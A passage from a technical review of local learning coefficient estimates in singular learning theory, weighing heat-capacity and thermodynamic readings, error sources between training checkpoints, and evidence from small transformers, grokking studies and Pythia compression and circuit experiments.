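The estimate λ̂ is almost a heat capacity. It is the average rise in loss above L_n(w*), divided by the temperature 1/(nβ), whereas heat capacity is the rate at which the average loss rises with temperature. If w* is the lowest point in the region, λ̂ is therefore the average of the heat capacity over all temperatures from zero up to the one used, rather than its value at that temperature. In the quadratic picture, a direction whose curvature is γ/(nβ) contributes 1/4 to λ̂ but only 1/8 to the heat capacity.

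The two can be computed from the same samples, because the heat capacity equals (nβ)² times the variance of L_n(w) over the sampled distribution. They are related by

heat capacity = λ̂ − dλ̂/d log(nβ),

so they agree exactly where λ̂ has a plateau. In the earlier example with 100 equally curved directions and 900 flat ones, λ̂ is 49.5 at nβ = 100 and the heat capacity is 49.0. With 1,000 curvatures spread evenly over twelve orders of magnitude, they are about 83 and 66. A researcher could therefore get a hint of a missing plateau from a single temperature, provided the variance excludes noise from using small batches. The comparison would still miss a false plateau.

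A variance also helps at checkpoints that aren't minima, since it can't be negative. λ̂ can be negative there because it depends on the loss at w*.

Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, uses the physical terms differently, identifying the heat capacity at β = 1 with Watanabe's singular fluctuation, which is distinct from λ and governs the gap between training and test error. Plummer equates the variance of the total log-likelihood with the sum of the variances for individual examples, which ignores the covariances between them. Even in a regular model with d parameters and plenty of data, the two aren't equal, because the variance of the total is about d/2 and the sum of the variances is about d. Plummer is right, though, that λ and the singular fluctuation can differ in singular models, and calling λ̂ "the heat capacity" without a formula may lead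 readers to confuse them.

### Learning capacity in trained networks

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured C without running a sampler around a trained network. They trained 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes, averaged the test loss at each size, and computed C from how quickly that average fell as the sample size grew.

| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
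|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| Wide-ResNet | Small photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| Recurrent network | Wikipedia text | 13.5 million | 5,777 ± 1,151 |
| LSTM | Wikipedia text | 14.0 million | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

The capacity was below 2 percent of the number of weights in every case, and it depended on the task. When the same fully connected network learned from synthetic inputs that varied in fewer and fewer directions, its capacity fell from 1,117 to 70. The method also works for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no parameter space in which to define λ.

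The capacity was a weaker guide to test loss. At a fixed sample size, the rank correlation between the two was 0.40 on the digits and 0.22 on the photographs. On text it was −0.03, so the capacity did not help choose between the two language models.

Chen and colleagues then equate the learning capacity with λ, but they derive this from Watanabe's asymptotic formula, so this step depends on the limit again. In their own data, the LSTM's capacity hadn't levelled off at the largest sample size. They also point out that changing N isn't equivalent to changing the temperature, as Watanabe does. Changing β reweights the same data instead of training on a different amount, and the resulting average energy is no longer the test loss. A λ̂ measured at nβ = 10 is therefore not the learning capacity of a network trained on ten examples, and their results don't transfer directly to LLC estimates.

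### Keeping the measurements and dropping the explanation

Vaintrob proposes keeping the experiments but describing them in the language of physics. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he compares singular learning theory to the harmonic oscillator, the ideal spring that physicists use to approximate many systems. The approximation is exact in some limit, but not every system is near that limit. He objects when researchers find an interesting thermodynamic quantity and then assume that a singularity explains it.

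He thinks that several good results from singular learning theory researchers didn't depend on that assumption. One is his own work with Nina Panickssery, in which the estimate tracked the description length of the algorithm that networks learned for modular addition. He still hopes that singularities will turn out to matter in some smaller set of relevant variables other than the weights themselves.

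His reading also implies that one temperature is not enough. In *The generalization phase diagram* (2025), he argues that the complexity of a task depends on how much error one tolerates. In his example, a program must recognize strings of ten letters that begin with certain listed prefixes: one prefix of one letter, n of two letters, n² of three letters, and so on, where n is the size of the alphabet. With n = 100, a program that always answers "no" is wrong 10 percent of the time. Memorizing one prefix reduces the error to 9 percent, memorizing 100 more reduces it to 8 percent, and reducing it by another percentage point takes 10,000 more.

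For a neural network, *Memorization-generalization in practice*, a later post in the same series, suggests sweeping the temperature and plotting the estimate against it. For simple algorithms, it predicts flat stretches separated by jumps, which occur where the noise has destroyed one group of circuits and starts to destroy a more efficient one. Among the cases it discusses, *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons* identified such measurements only for modular addition and linear regression.

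A sweep gives more than a check for plateaus. Write b for nβ and F(b) for the free energy at that temperature, with the pull towards w* included. Then

F(b₂) − F(b₁) = (b₂ − b₁)L_n(w*) + ∫ λ̂(b) d log b,

with the integral running from b₁ to b₂. The formula follows from the definition of λ̂ and needs no limit, no singularity and no minimum, only correct sampling. If λ̂ is constant, the integral is λ̂ log(b₂/b₁), which is where the λ log n in Watanabe's formula comes from. If it isn't, the area under the curve replaces λ log n. One measurement gives the height of the curve at one point. For Pythia, counting each of its 300 billion training tokens as an example, the ordinary posterior is at b = 300 billion, ten powers of ten above the b = 30 used by Urdshals and colleagues.

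### What each argument gives up

Under the mode theory, the estimate still describes the geometry around a minimum, and the theory specifies which patterns in the data contribute. But the estimate is no longer tied to the true data distribution, and the theory relies on constants that nobody has measured. The thermodynamic reading assumes much less. If the sampler has reached equilibrium, λ̂ is a well-defined average at any nβ, whatever the shape of the loss. But λ̂ then loses most of the properties that make λ attractive. It is no longer independent of the choice of coordinates or linked to Bayesian prediction error, and a low value no longer justifies inferring a singularity. It is also not quite a count of parameters, since LaMont and Wiggins found models whose learning capacity exceeds half the number of parameters at finite N.

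Under either argument, the estimated value depends on the resolution the experimenter chose. This puzzled a commenter on Vaintrob's post about temperature sweeps, who wrote that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant and that this doesn't affect the local learning coefficient. That is correct for the coefficient λ, but the estimate λ̂ does change with temperature away from a plateau, which is why a sweep can be informative.

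An LLC estimate is therefore incomplete without its nβ and γ. If the chain is too short to settle, the step size and number of steps are also needed. At γ = 300, a direction with a curvature of 30 counts for 50 percent of its full value at nβ = 10 and 75 percent at nβ = 30. Two groups measuring the same Pythia checkpoint, one at each value of nβ, could therefore get different estimates even if neither made a mistake.

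## Do changes between checkpoints reflect real changes in the network?

Most researchers who estimate the coefficient for transformers compare checkpoints from one training run, using the same data, nβ, γ and sampler for each. They argue that errors shared by all the checkpoints cancel in the comparison, so rises and falls in λ̂ would be informative even if its level is wrong.

The estimate λ̂ equals the local learning coefficient λ plus an error e, so the change in λ̂ between two checkpoints is the change in λ plus the change in e. If e is the same at both checkpoints, the change in λ̂ equals the change in λ. Ranking the checkpoints correctly requires only that any change in e be smaller in size than the change in λ or have the same sign.

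In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) say they can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate for transformers, but they believe that a part of the network with a higher estimate also has a higher true coefficient. They also point to several earlier studies in which such estimates gave a useful signal about training.

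Even if λ̂ tracks what a network learns, it may not track λ. In Furman and Lau's deep linear networks, λ̂ rose with each singular value that the network learned, although λ probably never changed.

### Stages of training in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ̂ while they trained their 3-million-parameter language model for 50,000 steps and their 50,000-parameter regression transformer for 500,000 steps. They reset the random seed before each estimate, so the sampler used the same batches and the same added noise at every checkpoint.

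They then smoothed the λ̂ curve and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for "close to zero", but once these are set, the division into stages needs no further judgement.

This gave five stages for each network. Hoogland and colleagues then looked for other changes in the same periods. In the table, a previous-token head is a part of the network that attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. We added the column showing the fall in loss multiplied by nβ.

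| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in λ̂ | nβ × fall in loss | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | 50.6 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | 26.5 | Uses token positions, learns common 3- and 4-token sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | 3.9 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | 8.7 | Induction heads |
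| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | 7.4 | None found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 21.3 | Learns to answer zero whatever the context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | 147 | Learns to use the context |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | 4.7 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, some normalization weights go to zero |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | 3.3 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
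| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | 1.9 | None found |

None of the other changes was detected with λ̂. For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training text, which matched most closely around the end of the stage. For LM2, they set the position information to zero and found that this began to make the network's predictions worse. For LM3 and LM4, they fed the network random tokens and measured where each attention head attended. During LM4, the loss late in a passage also fell relative to the loss near its start, which is the usual sign that a model has begun to learn from its context.

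The timing is approximate. Some heads had already begun to attend to the previous token in LM2, and the previous-token scores kept rising through LM4. Hoogland and colleagues also chose what to look for after identifying the stages, and something is nearly always changing during a long training run. But they took the induction-head measurements from other researchers' earlier work, so they hadn't tailored these to the stages.

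The stages recur when training is repeated. Across five runs of each network with different initial weights and data order, the first four language-model stages appeared every time, and LM5 split into further stages in three of the five runs. The regression transformer's five stages hardly varied.

### How much of this is just the loss?

λ̂ depends on the trained network's own loss. If the sampled networks' average loss stayed constant during a stage, λ̂ would rise by exactly nβ times the fall in the trained network's loss. The curve of λ̂ would then be the loss curve turned upside down.

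By our calculation this is almost exactly what happened in LR1, LR2 and LM4. While the induction heads formed in LM4, the loss fell by 0.40. Multiplied by 21.7 this is 8.7, and the estimate rose by 8.6. The sampler's perturbations therefore cancelled the whole improvement of that stage, which does tell us that the improvement was fragile. But the size of the rise adds very little to what the loss curve already contained. (This compares only the two ends of each stage, and the curves may differ in between.)

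A falling loss can't explain the declines in λ̂, because by itself it pushes λ̂ up. In LR4 the trained network's loss fell by 0.05 while the average loss of the sampled networks fell by 0.71, so moving the weights away from their trained values raised the loss much less than before. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapsing normalization weights account for part of this, because weights of zero create flat directions.

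In the regression transformer, at least, λ̂ reflected more than sharpness. The trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure curvature, showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while λ̂ was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while λ̂ fell.

### Attention heads

Wang and colleagues studied the same kind of two-layer language model one attention head at a time. In their "weight-refined" estimate, the sampler changes only one head's weights and holds all the others fixed. Their "data-refined" estimate measures the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code. The heads of one network have the same shape and use the same settings, so an argument from shared errors is more plausible here than for most comparisons.

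The heads' curves started out similar and then separated. Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by their curves with a standard clustering algorithm, and the groups matched the types they had separately identified from where each head attends. In the second layer, heads with high estimates tended to have memorized many short token patterns, not always contiguous. Heads with low estimates did something easier to describe, such as induction or matching brackets.

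More convincingly, the estimates suggested hypotheses that other methods could test. Two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a much higher estimate on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher estimate on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

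Wang and colleagues found a second effect using text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only simple patterns. From around LM3, the estimates on this text fell relative to those on real text, and the estimates for some first-layer heads that specialize in memorized patterns were among those that fell most. They guessed that these heads had begun to pass information to the second layer instead of predicting tokens themselves. To check, they disrupted only the signal from these heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. This damaged the second-layer head's performance on nested brackets from about the expected time. The damage on simple brackets was small by the end of training.

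These checks make it hard to dismiss the head estimates as noise. They don't test whether the estimates rank the heads in the same order as the true coefficients, since nobody knows those coefficients. Wang and colleagues also say they couldn't have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone, so the grouping depended on the shapes of whole curves.

### A solution that comes and goes

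Some networks learn one method and later replace it with another. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 input–output pairs. Each sequence came from one of M fixed linear functions. A network can solve each sequence as a new regression problem, using ridge regression, which works for any linear function. It can also memorize the M functions and work out which one is in use, which gives a lower loss on the training distribution but fails on new functions.

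With M between 16 and 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved on to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues established this without using λ̂. The networks' loss on new functions fell and then rose, and a principal component analysis of their outputs showed them moving towards ridge regression and then away from it.

They explain the detour as something like a Bayesian phase transition. This explanation requires memorizing to have lower loss but higher λ. The estimates were consistent with this: among fully trained networks that memorized, λ̂ increased with M and rose above that of the ridge networks at about the M where the detour began.

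But this compares finished networks trained on different data, not checkpoints. Changing M changes the loss function, so there is less reason to expect equal errors. The estimates for memorizing networks also levelled off above M = 32, which surprised Carroll and colleagues and may mean that those networks memorized incompletely. For M of 362 or more, the networks reached ridge regression and never left it, although in theory they eventually should. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the smaller terms of the free energy formula cancel between the two solutions, which is doubtful with millions of parameters. They list this assumption as a limitation.

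### Errors that change between checkpoints

The quadratic formula for λ̂ gives an example in which fixed settings don't help. Suppose that at checkpoint A the loss has 10 directions of curvature 100 and is flat in all others, while at checkpoint B it has 1,000 directions of curvature 0.1. The true coefficients are 5 and 500. With γ = 300 at both checkpoints, the estimates are:

| nβ | λ̂ at A | λ̂ at B |
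|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 125 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 485 |

At nβ = 10, the error is about −1 at A and −498 at B. A network that went from A to B during training would seem to become simpler even though its true coefficient increased a hundredfold. The order of the two estimates reverses near nβ = 27, between the values of 10 and 30 that researchers have used on Pythia-6.9B with the same γ.

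Real networks probably don't jump between such extremes, but their curvatures do change during training, sometimes for trivial reasons. If all the weights feeding a normalization step double, the output and λ stay the same, but λ̂ falls because it depends on the scale of the weights. Weights often grow for much of a training run, so a slow decline in λ̂ may reflect only that growth.

In practice, the error behaves differently in different models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimated coefficients for two families of models simple enough to have known values. The first family consisted of linear networks that pass 100 inputs through a bottleneck of r units to 100 outputs. Their true coefficient λ is 100r − r²/2, and the curve fitted to the estimates was about 87r − 0.43r², so the estimates were roughly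 12 percent too low across the range. The absolute error grew with λ, but the estimates were in the right order at every r, as the defence requires.

The other family was polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, fitted to 500 points. The estimates were lower than half the degree, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada attributes this to singularities, arguing that different coefficients can give the same function on a restricted interval. They can't, because two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points. The model is therefore regular on any interval, and λ is always half the number of coefficients.

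The interval does change the curvature. If the inputs are spread evenly, the curvature in the direction of the coefficient of x¹⁰ is about a million times smaller on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 than on the one from −1 to 1. The estimator can't resolve directions with so little curvature, so λ̂ changed with the scale of the inputs while λ stayed the same. In a deep network, the inputs to every layer but the first change scale during training, so the same error could appear between checkpoints.

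### Checkpoints on a slope

If a checkpoint isn't a minimum, the slope of the loss there also affects the estimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the simplest case, a loss with no curvature at all. Let g be the gradient at w* and x the displacement from w*, so that the loss is L(w*) + g·x. The sampled distribution is then

p(x) ∝ exp( −nβ g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖² ).

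Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with mean −nβg/γ and variance 1/γ in every direction. The samples settle downhill of w*, and their average loss is lower than L(w*) by nβ‖g‖²/γ. Multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

The loss also varies between samples, with variance ‖g‖²/γ. Multiplying this by (nβ)² gives the variance-based estimate, +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. The two methods give estimates of equal size and opposite sign, and neither estimate depends on degeneracy.

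The effect can be as large as the changes that researchers interpret. At the settings of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the formula gives −4.7‖g‖². If the gradient norm rose from 0 to 0.58 during LM3, this alone would lower λ̂ by 1.6, the whole decline reported for that stage. Upward curvature along the gradient would weaken the effect, so we can't conclude that the decline is an artefact. Repeating the training run doesn't settle the question, because a nonzero gradient would recur in every run just as a real change would.

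Cai trained five small image classifiers on handwritten digits for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and ran five sampling chains at each checkpoint with nβ = 10,000. The table gives averages over the five networks. All the estimates in a row come from the same chains. The three λ̂ columns differ only in the loss subtracted from the samples' average loss: the checkpoint's own loss (the usual choice), the lowest loss in the chain, or the lowest loss in the chain at epoch 100.

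| Epoch | Training loss | λ̂, checkpoint's loss | λ̂, lowest in chain | λ̂, lowest at epoch 100 | Variance, raw | Variance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

At epoch 1 the usual estimate is very negative, because the sampler continued the training and found networks with lower loss. The estimate stayed negative until about epoch 8. After that it rose, while the estimates with the other two reference losses fell. Between epochs 40 and 100, the sampled networks' average loss fell by 0.041 and the trained network's loss fell by 0.053. Multiplying the difference of 0.012 by 10,000 gives the rise of about 120 in the usual estimate. Whether the networks became more or less "complex" in this period therefore depends on the reference loss.

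### Noise in the variance

An estimate based on the variance of the loss needs no reference loss. But samplers usually measure the loss on small batches, so the measured loss varies even if the parameters don't move. This extra variation averages out in the mean but adds to the variance, which the estimator multiplies by (nβ)².

Cai corrects for batch noise by measuring the loss many times at each sampled parameter setting, here on 512 separate batches of 64 images. Cai uses the spread among these measurements to estimate how much of the variance is batch noise, then subtracts that part. Cai proves that the result is an unbiased estimate of the variance along the path the sampler took, whether or not the sampler has reached equilibrium.

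At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5 percent of the raw variance, compared with 55 percent at epoch 1 and 59 percent at epoch 100. Because the noise changed during training, it didn't cancel between checkpoints. After epoch 40, the raw variance fell in all five networks while the corrected variance rose. The corrected variance reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28 to 39 percent.

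There is little evidence that the rebound is a newly discovered stage of training. Cai repeated the measurement with pulls of four strengths, and the rebound appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of network and strength. But it mostly disappeared once Cai removed the part of each sample's loss that the gradient at the checkpoint predicts. At the main strength, only two of the five networks still showed it. Cai also doesn't identify anything else that changed near epoch 40, when the test loss was falling smoothly. The result is better evidence that an error can reverse a trend than that these networks went through a transition.

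### Grokking, and runs in which nothing happens

Grokking is a cleaner test than most because the network's accuracy on unseen examples shows when the change happens. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) study networks that learn addition modulo a prime p in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Each of the K hidden units squares its input, which makes the network simple enough for them to derive λ exactly at typical solutions.

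Each hidden unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Scaling the input weights up and the output weights down to match leaves the network's output unchanged, so only 3p − 1 directions per unit matter. Unless the network is very wide, a typical solution therefore has

λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 53, each unit adds 79 to λ, compared with 79.5 in a regular model, so typical solutions are barely degenerate. A solution that effectively uses fewer distinct units can have a much lower λ, because under further conditions that smaller number replaces K in the formula.

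Cullen and colleagues propose that grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ. They report that estimates of λ from the training data alone track the onset of generalization and vary with the severity of grokking. They caution that, for a fixed data set, λ indicates which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer but does not determine when gradient descent reaches it.

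Exact formulas for both kinds of solution would allow a direct test of the defence, by checking whether λ̂ drops by as much as λ does. Cullen and colleagues test the formula for the final, generalizing network by varying p and K. This is a useful check of how λ̂ scales across trained networks, but it doesn't measure the drop from one kind of solution to the other.

Lakkapragada tried to predict when transitions happen. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada computed the change in free energy from the loss and λ̂ before and after, and tested whether the time to grok depended exponentially on that change, as reaction rates in chemistry depend on energy. The relation had the expected sign but explained little of the variation. A similar test used toy models of superposition, which are tiny networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The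 direction of the relation in that test depended on the method used to detect the transitions, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. Neither result is strong evidence against λ̂, because chemical reaction rates depend on the barrier between two states, and estimates made before and after a transition don't measure that barrier.

In a 2026 experiment on the same toy models, 20 networks trained with identical settings except for the random seed were expected to show a sudden jump in the number of dimensions they used. Only about a quarter did so cleanly. In those runs, λ̂ was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen moments, but it did not respond to the much earlier appearance of the features themselves. With less sparse inputs, the network keeps just two features and no such jump occurs, yet λ̂ drifted about three times as much over training.

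Changing the sparsity changes the data and the loss, so the amounts of drift in the two settings aren't strictly comparable. λ̂ may still respond to some transitions, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that a large change in λ̂ indicates a transition. Researchers need that inference to find changes they don't already know about.

### What a sound comparison needs

The settings should be the same at every checkpoint, but there is more than one way to do this. Hoogland and colleagues kept γ constant, so growing weights alone can lower λ̂. Cai instead tied the width of the sampled region to the typical size of the weights, which removes the effect of scaling all the weights together but makes γ differ between checkpoints. A trend that appears under both conventions is more convincing than one that appears under only one of them.

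A sweep over nβ and γ would detect the reversal between checkpoints A and B. It has to cover the whole curve, because finding settings that work well at the final checkpoint reveals little about the order of earlier ones. Hoogland and colleagues did sweep these settings, but to find values at which the sampler was stable. Their language-model curve took about 200 GPU-hours with 20 chains per checkpoint, so repeating it at nine combinations of nβ and γ would take about 1,800 GPU-hours. With fewer chains, they needed only about two hours on Google's TPU chips for each additional training run, so a rough sweep is feasible for a network of this size.

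Repeated training runs show whether a change is typical of the network or specific to one run. The sampler also needs to be run several times with different noise, because using the same noise at every checkpoint smooths the curve and can make it look more precise than it is. In the regression transformer, estimates made with different noise had an average standard deviation of 4.2, larger than the entire rise of 3.6 in LR5.

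An independent marker is most persuasive if researchers choose it before they see the curve, or if they use λ̂ to predict something and then test the prediction, as with the induction head that specialized in code. They should also include a control run in which the event doesn't happen.

Any change in λ̂ should be compared with simpler explanations: nβ times the change in loss, the slope term −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, and a measure of curvature such as the trace of the Hessian. Of the changes in Hoogland and colleagues' table, the decline in LR4 has the best evidence of reflecting a real change in the network. λ̂ fell even though the falling loss would have pushed it up and the curvature was rising. The stage also appeared in all five training runs, and the normalization weights collapsed at the same time. Measuring the gradient norm, and λ̂ at a second value of nβ, would further strengthen the case.

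## What have the estimates shown in models of a billion parameters or more?

Nobody knows λ for a large language model, so researchers check λ̂ against other measurements. Urdshals and colleagues compared it with how much compression Pythia models tolerate and found that the two change together during training. In November 2026, a second group compared it with the roles of individual components in Pythia-1B. λ̂ partly matched those roles, but ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the match, and λ̂ was still growing at the largest inverse temperature they computed.

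### A code whose length depends on λ

A model can compress data because an item it predicts well takes few bits to encode. In a two-part code, the sender first specifies a distribution from the model, then sends the data in a code built from that distribution. Specifying the distribution more precisely lengthens the first part but shortens the second. The redundancy R_n is the length of the whole message minus the length of the data in a code built from the true distribution.

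Urdshals and colleagues prove that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, some two-part code has

R_n = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_P(1).

The proof covers the model with a finite grid, so that every distribution is within a small Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of some grid point. Each grid point gets a codeword of length log(V₀/V(ε)), where V₀ is the volume of the whole parameter space and V(ε) is the volume of the parameters within ε of that point. Distributions that occupy a lot of parameter space therefore have short codewords. The best ε is proportional to 1/n, because a finer grid would lengthen the codewords by more than it shortened the encoding of the n examples. With this ε, the volume law gives a codeword length of λ log n.

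The theorem again uses the fixed-dimension limit, and its λ is the global coefficient. It also requires independent examples, which Urdshals and colleagues call a "severe theoretical weakness" for language. They suggest treating each full context as one example.

That makes the theorem's bound on the remainder very loose, because the theorem also assumes that every distribution in the model gives every possible outcome at least some fixed probability. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^9,600 possible contexts of 2,048 tokens, and the fixed probability can be at most one divided by that number. By our calculation, the proof then bounds the remainder only to within about 22,000λ, while λ log n is 18.8λ at Pythia's 146 million contexts. The actual remainder may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

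### From the code to rounded weights

Quantization compresses a network by rounding each weight to one of a small number of levels. Urdshals and colleagues connect it to λ with an informal argument. Rounding with spacing h divides the parameter space into cells of volume about h^d. If the cell around w* must not have more volume than the region where the loss rises by less than ε, the number of bits per weight is about

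b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

Comparing volumes is weaker than requiring the cell to fit inside the region, since a long, thin region can have enough volume even though the cell sticks out of its sides. The paper presents the volume condition as a stand-in for the requirement that the cell fit.

The formula also can't account for the number of bits in their experiments. They allowed the loss to rise by ε = 0.5, so log₂(1/ε) is 1. Since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, but their rounding scheme needs at least four levels, which they count as two bits. Most of the bits must come from terms that the formula leaves out, such as the constant in the volume law. If λ rose by 100 in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the formula would add only about 0.00000001 bits per weight. So unless λ changes millions of times more than λ̂ does, the experiments test only whether λ̂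 and compressibility change together.

### How closely compression followed the estimate

Urdshals and colleagues used nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared to become unstable. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss began to climb steeply around there, and other tolerances gave similar curves.

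They also tried other ways to compress or disturb the weights. Factorization replaces some weight matrices with products of smaller ones.

| Method | Relation to λ̂ |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimize the loss | Higher λ̂, more levels needed; linear over selected checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98) |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, poorer linear fits |
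| Factorization | Mostly the same direction, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Higher λ̂, mostly less noise tolerated |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Curves too irregular to compare with λ̂ |

Urdshals and colleagues calculated the high R² values using only the checkpoints they included in each fit. They also describe the relation once as linear in the number of bits and once as linear in the number of levels. The formula predicts that it is linear in the number of bits, though the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

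More seriously, λ̂ and the number of levels both rise with training time, so any other quantity that rises steadily would also correlate well with the number of levels. In all but the three smallest models λ̂ rose smoothly, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives much the same curves. A better test would be a period in which λ̂ fell, or two models of the same size and training length with different λ̂. Comparing different sizes of Pythia wouldn't help much, because the sampler's step size ranged from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest.

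The result for equal-sized noise is surprising because this disturbance is the most like what the sampler does. Under the quadratic approximation, the damage from this noise is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, and so is λ̂ when the pull toward w* is strong. A checkpoint with a higher λ̂ should therefore tolerate less noise. Urdshals and colleagues think the relation is probably complicated by changes in the size of the weights during training. The sampled networks may also be too far from w* for the quadratic approximation to hold, and the sampler's adaptive steps give some weights more noise than others. Whatever the cause, λ̂ in these models was probably not simply proportional to the trace.

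Urdshals and colleagues regard the fits as an independent check that λ̂ contains meaningful information about large models, but they list the likely gap between λ̂ and λ as a main limitation.

### A circuit found by other means

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses a task with a known algorithm. The model reads strings of nested brackets of four types and has to predict the correct type wherever a closing bracket comes next. The standard algorithm keeps a stack of the open brackets and closes the most recent one.

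At the end of training, Pythia-1B was only moderately good at predicting closing brackets. Its top prediction was correct 59.5 percent of the time, and most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also allowed. When its choices were limited to the four closing brackets, it was correct 86 percent of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of neurons that processes each position separately), for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues looked for the model's circuit, the components that carry out this computation together, by changing or removing components' outputs and observing the effect on the predictions. They did not use λ̂ for this. The circuit they found has 26 components, which encode the current bracket, update the stack, read off the required type and turn it into a prediction.

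They tested the circuit on new strings. Removing the 24 directions that represent the stack from the outputs of eight early components reduced accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing random sets of 24 directions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

### Staying where the predictions hold

Ji and colleagues measured the geometry of a component by moving only its weights. Their loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's, averaged over the positions before a closing bracket. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum and the slope errors described earlier can't occur. But the measured coefficient belongs to this loss on bracket strings rather than to Pythia's training loss.

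They also defined a region of preserved predictions. A displacement counts as inside if the divergence is at most 0.02, the ordinary loss changes by at most 0.1, and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. It must meet these conditions at its full size and at a half and a quarter of it, and no weight matrix may move by more than half its typical size. (The typical size is the root mean square of the matrix's entries.)

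The usual sampler, SGLD, left this region every time. Ji and colleagues ran it for 160 steps on five individual components and on the full model, at four checkpoints, with two chains for each of the 24 combinations. The table gives medians at the end of the chains.

| γ | nβ | Step size | Displacement ÷ typical weight | Chains ending inside | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 636 | 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 1.6 |
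| 100 | 636 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 2.2 |
| 0.012–0.1 | 1.77 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | not stated | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.0002 |

The value 636 is n/log n for the 5,475 scored positions, so the first two rows use the temperature given by Watanabe's theorem for that data set. The noise alone explains the displacement, because at a step size of 10⁻⁵, 160 steps of noise move each weight by about 0.04, larger than the typical size of a weight in this model.

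With γ = 100, λ̂ was also negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. These runs used the ordinary loss on the correct brackets, and the checkpoint isn't a minimum of that loss. The gradient was much weaker than the noise, but it still trained the model on the small batch of strings, and the loss fell below its starting value.

Holding the weights to within 5 percent of their typical size requires a γ of about 700,000. With γ that large and nβ at the values in the table, the loss has almost no effect on the chain, and the pull towards w* determines nearly all of its behavior. In principle, raising nβ along with γ would fix this. Ji and colleagues tried large nβ with a more exact sampler, which accepts or rejects each proposed step, but most of its convergence failures occurred at nβ of 100,000 and above.

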